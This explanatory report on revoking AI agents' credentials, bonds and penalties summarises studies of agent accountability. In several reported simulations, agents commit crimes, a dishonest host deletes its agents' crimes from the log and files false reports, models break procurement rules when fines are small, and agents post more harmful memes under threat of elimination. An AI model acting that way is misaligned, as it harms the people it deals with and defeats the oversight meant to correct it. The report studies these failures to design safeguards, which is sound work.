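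Some rules would require more detail, such as proof that a developer had run a safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip processes it, will eventually let customers prove such things without showing their data to their cloud provider, though they expect this to need more research.

To reassure customers, Nvidia has promised to publish the code of the program they install, so that they can see what it sends. The program can only read data, so an intruder could not use it to shut down a data centre. However, the data goes to a portal that Nvidia hosts, so customers have to trust Nvidia with it.

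Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Offline licensing would come close to adding a slow kill switch, because a regulator could stop chips, but only by declining to renew their licences and waiting for the current ones to run out. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone.

Petrie suggests giving keys to several regulators and requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of them. With three regulators, a thief would need to steal two keys, and no single government could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Two governments together still could, so a foreign buyer would want to know which governments held the keys.

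## How quickly a credential can be revoked

A chip with a one-week licence can keep working for days after a regulator decides to stop it. An agent's credential can expire much sooner, because software can renew it every few minutes or even seconds. But an agent can do a lot in a few minutes, and an expired credential stops it only where someone checks the credential.

### From issue to check

Suppose a catering company wants an agent to order supplies for up to 500 dollars a day. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe three parties to a digital credential: the issuer that vouches for the agent, the holder that presents the credential, and the verifier, or relying party, that checks it. If the relying party is a wholesaler, the process could work like this:

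1. The issuer confirms who the company is and records it as the agent's principal. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The issuer writes a short statement containing the agent's identifier, public key, spending limit and expiry date. It signs the statement with its own private key, and the signed statement is the credential.
3. When the agent places an order, the wholesaler sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key and returns it with the credential.
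4. The wholesaler uses the issuer's public key to check the credential and the agent's public key to check the reply. It then looks at the expiry date, the spending limit and whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

Many agents skip the third step. They carry API keys (passwords for programs) or "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who has them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave these credentials unprotected in logs and configuration files.

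Signing the random number stops a thief who has only the credential, but the operator can still copy the private key along with the agent unless the key is locked inside a security chip. Even then, a thousand instances could have the same chip sign their requests.

The catering agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to buy vegetables. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* recommends giving each sub-agent a narrower token, as in an A-corp, by exchanging the main agent's token. The new token would name the sub-agent and its delegator, and it could never allow more than the delegator was allowed to do. When the company retired the main agent, its sub-agents' credentials would be cancelled too.

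Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID to keep this information in one place. The ID is at minimum a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, and it can also include the agent's certificates and a link to the person or company behind the agent. The tokens usually used today follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use an account on another without knowing the password. Such a token works at a single service, so a bank cannot use it to tell that an agent now applying is the one that cheated a wholesaler last week. A shared ID could make this possible and could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

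Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private version, from a workshop in August 2026, that uses pseudonyms only a registry can trace to the principal. They call the pseudonyms "pairwise", which usually means that each relying party sees a different one. If so, the wholesaler and the bank could not discover that they had dealt with the same agent unless the registry told them.

Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and for agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. A 20-millisecond agent would be gone before anyone could revoke its credential, so any sanction would have to fall on the agent that started it or on the principal.

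### Standards still in draft

As of late 2026, there is no agreed standard for any of this. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 responses and describes the resulting demonstration project as still "planned".

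NIST has made more progress on tokens in general. In September, it and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance on how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

NIST's agent project is about agents inside organisations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. That is a sensible place to start, because a company can identify its own agents, but it postpones work on the external agents that a bank or shop would most want to check.

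The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is considering several proposals. Sharif's *Agent Identity Framework* (2026) outlines an "agent passport" that a relying party could verify offline. The document is one person's draft, defines no protocol and expires in February 2027. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), another draft, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, treats agents much like other software that companies already identify to one another.

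Sharif argues that OAuth identifies the program an agent runs in, not the agent itself, so revoking access affects the whole program. Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks in April 2026. Sharif works for a security company and is promoting a fix, but even if the survey overstated the problem several times over, most of these servers would still not detect that an issuer had revoked an agent's credential.

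### The delay under each method

With an online status check, the relying party asks the issuer about a credential each time an agent presents it. A revocation takes effect almost immediately, but the issuer can see every deal the agent makes. If the issuer's server is down, the relying party has to either turn every agent away or accept credentials that the issuer may have revoked.

With a published list, the relying party downloads the status of all credentials at intervals and looks up each agent in its own copy. At one bit per credential, a list of a million credentials takes up only 125 kilobytes. The issuer does not learn whom the agent deals with, but the relying party does not find out about a revocation until it next downloads the list.

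Instead of revoking a credential, an issuer can make credentials short-lived and refuse to renew them for an agent it wants to stop. The drawback is that credentials need constant renewal. A thousand agents with five-minute credentials need 12,000 renewals an hour.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a variation in which a sub-agent's credential works only while the agent above it keeps sending a signal. The last three rows of the table use figures from that paper.

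| Method | Longest delay with a working connection | If the relying party cannot reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Online check at every transaction | Almost none | The relying party must refuse everyone or risk accepting a revoked agent |
| List downloaded every hour | 1 hour | Until the connection returns or the credential expires |
| One-hour OAuth token, no status check | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Five-minute certificate | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
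| Heartbeat credential | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

These delays start when someone decides to revoke the credential, and by then most of the harm may have happened. If an agent steals 50 dollars a minute and its victims take two days to notice, it has stolen 144,000 dollars before anyone acts. A one-hour token lets it take up to 3,000 dollars more, and a heartbeat credential about 33, so the faster method reduces the total loss by only 2 per cent. If fraud software spots the theft within a minute, the totals are 3,050 dollars and 83 dollars, and the faster method prevents 97 per cent of the loss. Fast revocation is therefore worthwhile mainly where detection is also fast, as it often is in card payments.

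### A test of heartbeat credentials

Deochake, who works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, designed the scheme to cut off "zombie" agents, which keep working after their operator has shut down the agent that directed them. Every ten seconds the directing agent, or parent, signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that gives the current time period. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request and sign the request with its own key. The relying party needs only the parent's public key and a clock, and it rejects any heartbeat that is too old.

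The longest time that a zombie can keep acting is

delay ≤ maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, revocation takes up to 40 seconds if the clocks agree, and up to 70 if the relying party's clock is 30 seconds slow. The operator only has to stop the parent. It doesn't have to send a shutdown message to every sub-agent or to the services they use.

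In the test the longest delay was 39.2 seconds. Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth 2.0, dividing the 3,600-second life of a one-hour token by 40 seconds. That assumes nobody checks the token again after it is issued. The improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold, and a relying party that asked the issuer every time could detect a revocation in less than 40 seconds while its connection worked. The main advantage of heartbeats is that the limit still holds when the connection fails.

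Authentication added little delay. A complete authentication took 0.26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carried out five programming and database tasks, the checks increased the total time by 0.71 per cent, from 19.56 to 19.70 seconds.

Deochake also built a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels. Stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds; the limit for that test's settings was 20 seconds. In another test, Deochake told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The agent obeyed, but all ten of its further attempts failed because the check happened outside the agent.

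Agents can still do a lot during a short delay in revocation, especially if their operator can start copies cheaply. Five agents made 48 tool calls (requests to use another program) in the 11.9 seconds before their credentials stopped working. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and at that rate they could have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. A thousand agents working at the same pace per agent would make about 32,000 calls in 40 seconds.

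The operator could shorten the delay by requiring more recent heartbeats, but this would lock out honest agents more often. In a simulation that lost 10 per cent of heartbeats in transit, relying parties wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11 per cent when the limit was 10 seconds. A 40-second break in delivery would stop every agent under the affected parent. Deochake thinks this is the right default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, but a hospital or a trading firm might disagree.

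A larger limitation in holding operators to account is that the scheme relies on them to stop their own agents, and a dishonest operator would leave the parent running. Deochake acknowledges that the offline guarantee fails if an attacker obtains the parent's signing key. Someone must then tell the relying parties over the network to stop accepting that key, and the same would be true if an operator misused its own key.

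If a registry sent the top-level heartbeats itself, it could cut off any operator in under a minute, without the operator's help. But if the registry's own system failed for longer than that, every agent registered with it would stop too, so a lot of economic activity would depend on one signal.

A test of this kind also cannot show whether anyone would adopt the scheme. Every service in the experiments checked for heartbeats because Deochake had programmed it to. Adding the check took only 14 to 18 lines of code in three common ways of building agents. But a business gains little by checking until many agents carry the credential, and operators have little reason to adopt it until many businesses check. Chan and colleagues make the same point about agent IDs. The proposal by Hadfield and colleagues lets businesses ignore identity altogether, so an agent whose ID the registry had revoked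 could still deal with any business that did not check.

### Lessons from web certificates

The web has had revocable credentials for decades. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate confirming that it controls the bank's web address. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate and is supposed to revoke it if a thief copies the server's private key.

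In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read a server's memory, including its private key, without leaving a trace. Affected websites needed to install a fix, obtain a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate. Durumeric, Li and colleagues found in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 73 per cent of the vulnerable sites they followed installed the fix within a month, but only 10 per cent replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 per cent reused the old key, which made the replacement useless. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), found that 60 per cent of the sites that obtained new certificates had not revoked the old ones. A fifth of those old certificates had at least two years left before they expired.

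These site owners were mostly honest, and revocation was in their own interest. They neglected it anyway, probably because their sites worked just as well without it.

Many browsers would have ignored the revocations anyway. Liu, Tome and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). Desktop browsers often failed to check whether a certificate had been revoked, and mobile browsers never checked. Google's Chrome used a built-in list that covered 0.35 per cent of all revoked certificates.

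Browsers that checked with the certificate authority whether a certificate had been revoked usually accepted it if they got no reply, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have made thousands of websites unreachable. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can often also block the check. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. A bank that accepted AI agents whenever a credential registry was offline would have the same problem, and dishonest operators would have a reason to attack the registry.

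Browser makers and certificate authorities have changed how they handle revocation. In 2025 Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, closed its online service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked, mainly because the service could reveal which websites people visited. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of revoked certificates and checks it on the user's computer. Certificates also expire sooner. Under a schedule that authorities and browser makers agreed on in April 2025, their maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

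A 47-day lifetime is still about 100,000 times as long as the delay in Deochake's test. It may be short enough for a website, which keeps the same address for years, but an agent could finish its work and disappear in an afternoon. Short-lived credentials also depend on automatic renewal. That suits a website whose key might be stolen, but letting a credential expire works as a punishment only if the renewal software checks for sanctions before issuing the next one and the operator can't get one from a more lenient issuer.

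The web's strongest sanction is for browsers to stop trusting a lenient certificate issuer. In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Google and Mozilla later withdrew trust from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, for issuing certificates without proper checks. They did this in stages, ending in 2018, because so many websites depended on Symantec that an immediate ban would have disrupted much of the web.

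So the threat of rejection is credible even against a large issuer, but carrying it out took more than a year. The threat works because a handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and each can reject an issuer on behalf of hundreds of millions of people. Banks, shops and websites that deal with agents share no such software. Payment networks and the largest cloud providers probably come closest to filling that role.

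Without such pressure, issuers may have little reason to be strict with paying customers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which sold privacy certificates to websites and often did not do the checks it claimed to do. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

### Models that keep running

A downloaded open-weight model keeps running after its credential is revoked, so its users lose only the services that check whether the credential is still valid. Even that would matter to a growing number of American companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that start-ups and large companies,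 including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have adopted these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

Suppose officials revoked the registration of one such model. A company that used it to sort customer complaints on its own servers would notice nothing, because no relying party would be checking the registration. If the company also used the model to pay suppliers, and its bank checked registrations, the payments would stop within seconds or minutes. But the company might need years to replace the model, so officials would be under great pressure to delay the revocation, as browser makers did with Symantec. The speed of the credential system hardly matters when the decision to revoke is delayed in this way.

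Companies like these are easy to find, and a court can order them to stop using a model. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. For federal contracts, the government would be the relying party and could refuse to pay a contractor that used a Chinese model, but it would need a way to tell which model the contractor was running.

Ramil and colleagues identify an agent partly by its model's hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. However, any change to the weights produces a different hash, so if a company customised a banned model, the new version would not be on the list of banned models. An agent could also report the hash of an approved model while running another. Ramil and colleagues would try to detect this by comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the model it claims to use.

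A fraudster running an open-weight model on a private machine can pass the agent off as a person. Many people already give agents their own passwords, and the NIST post warns that a business may then struggle to tell the agent from its user. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to a user while keeping the two distinct, but this work is at an early stage. Until such credentials are available, an agent whose credential has been revoked can log in with a person's name and password. If it cannot get a bank account that way, Hadfield and colleagues expect it might turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks built in.

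## Simulations of AI agents facing penalties and collateral

An agent that loses a credential or a deposit may continue by other means. The loss deters misconduct only if it changes what the agent or its principal does next. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using simulations to look for such changes. Some of the simulated agents are language models, while others are short programs that follow fixed rules and so cannot be deterred.

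### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling money when someone hires an AI agent. If the customer risks only the fee, as when an agent makes slides, the fee stays in escrow, a neutral account, until an evaluator has checked the work. If the agent must handle the customer's own money before anyone can check the result, the standard adds an underwriter, which charges a premium, may demand collateral from the provider, and repays the customer if the job fails.

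In their example, a user called Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's AI assistant offers a fee of 50 cents. The provider's agent asks for two dollars, and both sides sign an agreement at that price.
2. The assistant puts the two dollars in escrow.
3. The underwriter agrees to cover the job for a premium of 20 cents and collateral of one dollar. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the dollar.
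4. The assistant approves the release of the 10 dollars. Either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
5. The provider's agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.

If everything is in order, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If the 10 dollars are gone and the policy covers the loss, Andy gets the fee back, the provider forfeits its one-dollar collateral, and the underwriter pays the other nine dollars. At a premium of 20 cents, the underwriter breaks even if about one such job in 45 fails.

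The collateral is too small to deter theft. A provider that keeps the 10 dollars and forfeits its one-dollar bond gains nine dollars, compared with two dollars for honest work. Deterrence would have to come from something else the provider could lose.

The underwriter in the simulation sets its terms with two formulas:

collateral = σ × M, where σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (q − m)))

premium = q × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

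M is the customer's money and q is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The midpoint, m, is the risk at which the underwriter demands half of M as collateral, and s sets how sharply the demand rises around that point. The premium is the average loss that the collateral does not cover, plus a margin, λ.

With M at 100 dollars, m at 0.2, s at 10 and no margin, a provider with a 15 per cent chance of failure must post about 38 dollars, and the customer pays a premium of 9.34 dollars. At a 40 per cent chance of failure, the provider must post 88 dollars, but the premium falls to 4.77 dollars because the provider's own money covers most of the loss.

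### Results from 5,000 simulated jobs

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. Half the jobs involved less than about 55 dollars, but a few were very large. Customers estimated each provider's risk from an imperfect memory of 100 past jobs, and bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium. Providers posted collateral 90 per cent of the time when the amount required was negligible and 10 per cent of the time when it equalled the full sum involved in the job. If a provider refused, the customer cancelled half the time and otherwise went ahead without cover.

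When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged no margin, customers bought cover for 44.6 per cent of jobs. Their average loss was 61 per cent lower than it would have been without an underwriter, but the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412 dollars. A 10 per cent margin raised the balance to 3,419 dollars, and a 60 per cent margin produced the highest balance, 9,431 dollars. At a 100 per cent margin, customers bought cover for only 12.6 per cent of jobs, and the reduction in losses fell to 24 per cent.

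Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. The conclusion is sound, but the underwriter's deficit of 1,412 dollars is weak evidence for it. A premium without a margin covers losses only on average, so the final balance can be above or below zero by chance, and a deficit of that size is unremarkable when a few jobs are very large. Misjudging risk did far more damage. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing for cover. Customers took the cover for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter's balance fell to −67,483 dollars.

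Having an underwriter also reduced the number of failures, by 12 to 23 per cent depending on the margin, but only because some providers refused to post collateral and customers then cancelled some of the riskier jobs. Collateral could not deter failure, because the simulation fixed each provider's chance of failure before the underwriter asked for collateral. A provider with 88 dollars at stake failed as often as it would have with nothing at stake. The study therefore tests how well collateral screens out risky jobs and how well cover compensates customers. In the simulation, providers facing the same demand for collateral were equally likely to refuse, whatever their real quality. Screening could work better in practice, since a provider that knows it is reliable has less reason to refuse.

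Some of the seven people behind the standard have a commercial interest in it. Two work for t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and a third works for Virtuals ACP, whose system for trade between agents already uses escrow.

### Blocking and punishing crime in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) used language models that could, in principle, respond to punishment. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents running xAI's Grok had all died within four days. In their version, ten Grok agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. They preregistered hypotheses for four studies totalling 79 runs.

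Under the strictest rule, software blocked all four kinds of crime. The agents made 124 attempts in eight runs and committed no crimes, which was more or less guaranteed because a blocked action cannot run. A looser rule gave the town an allowance for each kind of crime, much like a quota. In one run, the agents used up the allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

Punishment was much less effective. In the second study, victims and witnesses could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. The towns with punishment had 267 and 260 crimes over five runs each, compared with 191 in the towns without it. The third study let agents report from anywhere and compared witness evidence with a signed record of every action. The chance of proving a crime through witnesses followed police statistics from New South Wales. Witness evidence succeeded in 21 of 50 reports,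 compared with 36 of 39 for signed records.

One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study. Each agent took one turn per game hour, and the typical offender committed another crime on its next turn after a sanction. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

Most of the crimes were intimidation. Each intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that determined its pay for work, but the offender lost 210 points if a report of the crime was proven. This penalty differs from losing a bond in three ways. The offender did not have to put up money before it could act. It could earn the points back by offending, since three more intimidations brought in 240. And no person or company lost anything when Anchor did.

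The penalty was also too small to deter an offender that cared only about its score. Agents reported about one crime in three, so even when a signed record made proof nearly certain, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected penalty for an intimidation at about 69 points, less than the 80 it gained. With witnesses instead, the expected penalty was about 34 points. By the same calculation, the full penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with the signed record, or 500 with witnesses, to outweigh the gain.

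A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor. It was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontation, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. When the researchers removed the practical benefits of Influence in the second study, crime did not clearly fall. The sanctions therefore failed against an agent instructed to do what they were meant to stop, which is weak evidence of how they would affect an agent that wants to keep its money.

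The other nine agents showed a faint sign of deterrence. They committed 28 crimes in the towns with witnesses and 11 in those with the signed record. However, the prompts in the second group also included a warning that a reported crime was always proven, and the warning may have caused the difference. There were only five pairs of runs, all using the same model.

### A dishonest record keeper

The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and combined blocking with sanctions. One organisation, which included Anchor, ran the platform, kept the only log and judged every report. No crimes occurred as long as that organisation was honest.

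The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It allowed its own agents' crimes and deleted them from the log. Over five runs Anchor committed 71 crimes, and the host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It also filed 55 false reports against innocent agents of the other organisations and upheld every one. If the penalties had been forfeited bonds, the host could have used false reports to seize the other organisations' deposits.

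The same cheating failed when every organisation held a copy of the record and checked each action itself. No organisation could alone approve its own agents' actions or decide a report against a rival, so no crime or false report succeeded. This again followed from the design, and nobody tried to attack the software. The victims' behaviour was less predictable. They filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had never upheld one. No agent proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, so principals should not count on their agents to notice that a judge is corrupt.

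Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three researchers designed its system of rules. They disclose this interest, report every run and have published their code and data.

### Fines that reduce compliance

A company can be fined for a decision its AI agent made. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models advise a company's staff on purchases. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers ran each combination of model and conditions about 25 times.

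When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a fine of 2,400 dollars, with an audit described as unlikely, cut compliance from 100 to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4. Compliance did not change for five models, and most of the other declines were too small to be strong evidence with so few trials. A fine of 7,200 dollars with a likely audit restored Gemini's compliance to 100 per cent.

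Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a daycare centre began fining parents who were late and more parents came late. The fine had replaced an obligation to be on time with a price for being late. Gemini's behaviour also fits the deterrence inequality. If "unlikely" means a one in five chance, the small fine costs the company 480 dollars on average, while breaking the rule saves it 2,400. If "likely" means four in five, the large fine costs 5,760 on average. Before a fine was introduced, the model followed the rule without making this calculation.

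News of enforcement also had a large effect. With a softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined. Gemini's compliance rose from 12 to 80 per cent. Mentioning a company that had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was clear in only two models. Office pressure could outweigh all these effects. With the same wording and fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time when an employee pleaded an urgent deadline.

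### Penalties in simulated markets and games

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways of controlling cheats in a market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and had to trade for two others. Ng and Shen added "trolls", simple programs that always cheat, until there were 16. The table gives the average total that honest agents earned over 200 rounds.

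| Arrangement | Consequence for a cheat | Honest agents' total |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Cannot cheat if both sides use the mediator | 1,556 |
| Free choice of partners | Others can stop trading with it | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warnings, fines, then suspension for three rounds | 1,288 |
| No formal rules | A bad name at most | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Pays the victim 6 points | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | A lower score | 1,105 |
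| Court | Pays 5 points if a victim files a complaint and wins | 852 |
| Private punishment | Loses 3 points for each point the punisher spends | 685 |

The mediator works like escrow, because it completes both halves of a trade or neither. Contracts come closest to a bond, although agents did not have to deposit the penalty in advance. The six-point penalty was twice the value of a unit of goods, yet agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. Many other agents avoided contracts, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 without rules to 2,717 with contracts. The penalty also seems to have deterred honest traders, and bonds could do the same.

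The ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. It also favours prevention, because the cheating programs were written to cheat every time and no penalty could deter them. A fairer test would include programs that stop cheating when it no longer benefits them.

Several experiments have used public goods games, in which each player can contribute to a common pot or benefit from other players' contributions without giving anything. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that among people, final contributions rise by about twelve tokens when players can pay to punish one another. Among language-model agents, they fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had given most, so the penalties, if they had any effect, discouraged generosity.

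Those are small models, but better reasoning does not necessarily help. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which conventional models contributed 69 to 94 per cent when players could punish each other. Reasoning models contributed only 27 to 63 per cent, and explicitly worked out that they would gain more by letting others contribute.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B played the residents of several countries identified only by letters. The residents chose theft, assault or prostitution less often when they believed the punishment was more severe. However, each test was a single decision in which the model was told how harsh the law was and asked what a person would do. A model could answer this way because it learned in training that people fear prison, even if it has nothing to fear from punishment itself.

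### Threatening an agent with removal

Removing an agent from a simulation is the closest simulated equivalent of revoking its credential. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for points, using 98 real events. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability. All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach a points target or face elimination, with an average increase of 14.8 percentage points.

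That threat was tied to poor earnings rather than bad conduct, but it suggests how sanctions might backfire. A fine that leaves an agent nearly out of money could put it under the same pressure.

Sakib and colleagues also held a tournament in which moderators sometimes removed harmful posts. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and 34.5 per cent after a round without one. The researchers conclude that removal did not deter agents, but the comparison cannot establish this. Some agents chose harmful memes in about 22 per cent of rounds and others in more than 90 per cent. The agents that chose them most often had more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that followed a removal. The same pattern could appear even if each removal made an agent slightly less likely to choose another harmful meme.

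Nine of the ten agents would have scored higher without their harmful choices. They seem to have overestimated what harmful memes would earn. A penalty larger than the true gain may therefore fail to deter an agent that overestimates the gain.

### Whether the sanction reaches the agent or its principal

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes penalties that reduce a learning agent's reward from restrictions on what an agent may do or whom it may deal with. A reward penalty during training can change the model. The language models in these experiments were not retrained after a penalty, so it could affect their choices only through what they read in their prompts and records. Some responded strongly to a written mention of a fine, and others ignored it. These responses are too unreliable to support a bond scheme that depends on deterring the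 agent itself.

Exclusion does not depend on how the agent reacts, because an excluded agent cannot act. It may also make other punishment unnecessary. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) simulated agents editing a shared knowledge base under a system of increasingly severe sanctions, but no agent triggered a sanction in 500 rounds. The reputation system had already reduced the influence of agents that misbehaved. The simulation did not test whether the sanctions would deter the people who operate such agents, and neither it nor the other experiments put a real principal's money at risk.

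The case for sanctioning principals is therefore indirect but fairly strong, because principals control the things that changed behaviour most. In the purchasing experiment, average compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent depending on the model, and a company can choose its model. It can also tell the agent to obey the law whatever an employee asks. Okamoto and colleagues found that this instruction raised compliance under pressure by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. A company with a bond at stake would have a reason to test for such differences, and to block forbidden purchases outright if instructions did not work. In the town simulation, Anchor had no owner, but an owner could probably have prevented most of the crime by rewriting a few lines of Anchor's profile.

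## The record of bonds and insurance

American mining and drilling companies have posted bonds with regulators for decades, so there is a long record of how bonds work in practice. The bond secures a promise to "reclaim" the land, which means plugging wells, filling in pits and replanting. If a company breaks the promise, the regulator can spend the bond on the work. If the bond is too small, taxpayers make up the difference or the land stays as it is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly compared these bonds with cleanup costs.

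### Full-cost bonds and flat bonds

The Bureau of Land Management, the largest manager of federal land, rarely asked miners of gold, copper and other hard-rock minerals for a bond in the 1980s. From 1990 it required bonds for larger mines, but generally limited them to $2,000 an acre. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) counted 48 sites that operators had left without cleaning them up. The bureau had cleanup cost estimates for 43 of them, totalling about $136 million. Bonds and other guarantees covered $69 million of this, and government agencies and others had contributed $10.6 million, leaving $56.4 million unfunded. Some operators had posted too little or nothing at all, and some of the firms that had guaranteed the bonds were bankrupt.

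In 2001 the bureau began requiring hard-rock miners to cover the full estimated cost of clean-up before they started work. By October 2017 it held more than $3 billion for 1,425 operations. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) reported that this was only about $11 million less than the bureau thought it needed, and that 4 per cent of operations had posted too little. This is a large improvement, although the bureau made the estimates itself and nobody knows the true cost of a clean-up until it is done.

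For oil and gas wells, the same bureau instead let an operator post a $10,000 bond for all its wells on one lease, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for all its wells in one state or $150,000 for all its wells in the country. The amounts dated from 1951 and 1960, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation.

GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds worth an average of $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000. Of the bonds that GAO could match to wells, 84 per cent were too small to cover the cleanup even at $20,000 a well. One bond covered 6,654 wells, which would be about $23 a well if the bond was set at the nationwide minimum.

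Under a blanket bond, each new well adds to the eventual clean-up bill but not to the bond. GAO pointed out that operators would have a reason to clean up wells promptly if the bond grew with each new well and shrank with each one they cleaned up. A single bond for any number of AI instances would have the same flaw as a blanket bond.

The bureau could have demanded more from risky operators, but 82 per cent of bonds stayed at the minimum. In 2024 it raised the minimums and abolished nationwide bonds. The table compares the minimums with the cost of cleaning up the average number of wells GAO found under each type of bond, using the bureau's average cost of $71,000 a well.

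| Bond | Average wells covered | Clean-up cost | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $710,000 | $10,000 (1.4%) | $150,000 (21%) |
| One state | 49 | $3.5 million | $25,000 (0.7%) | $500,000 (14%) |

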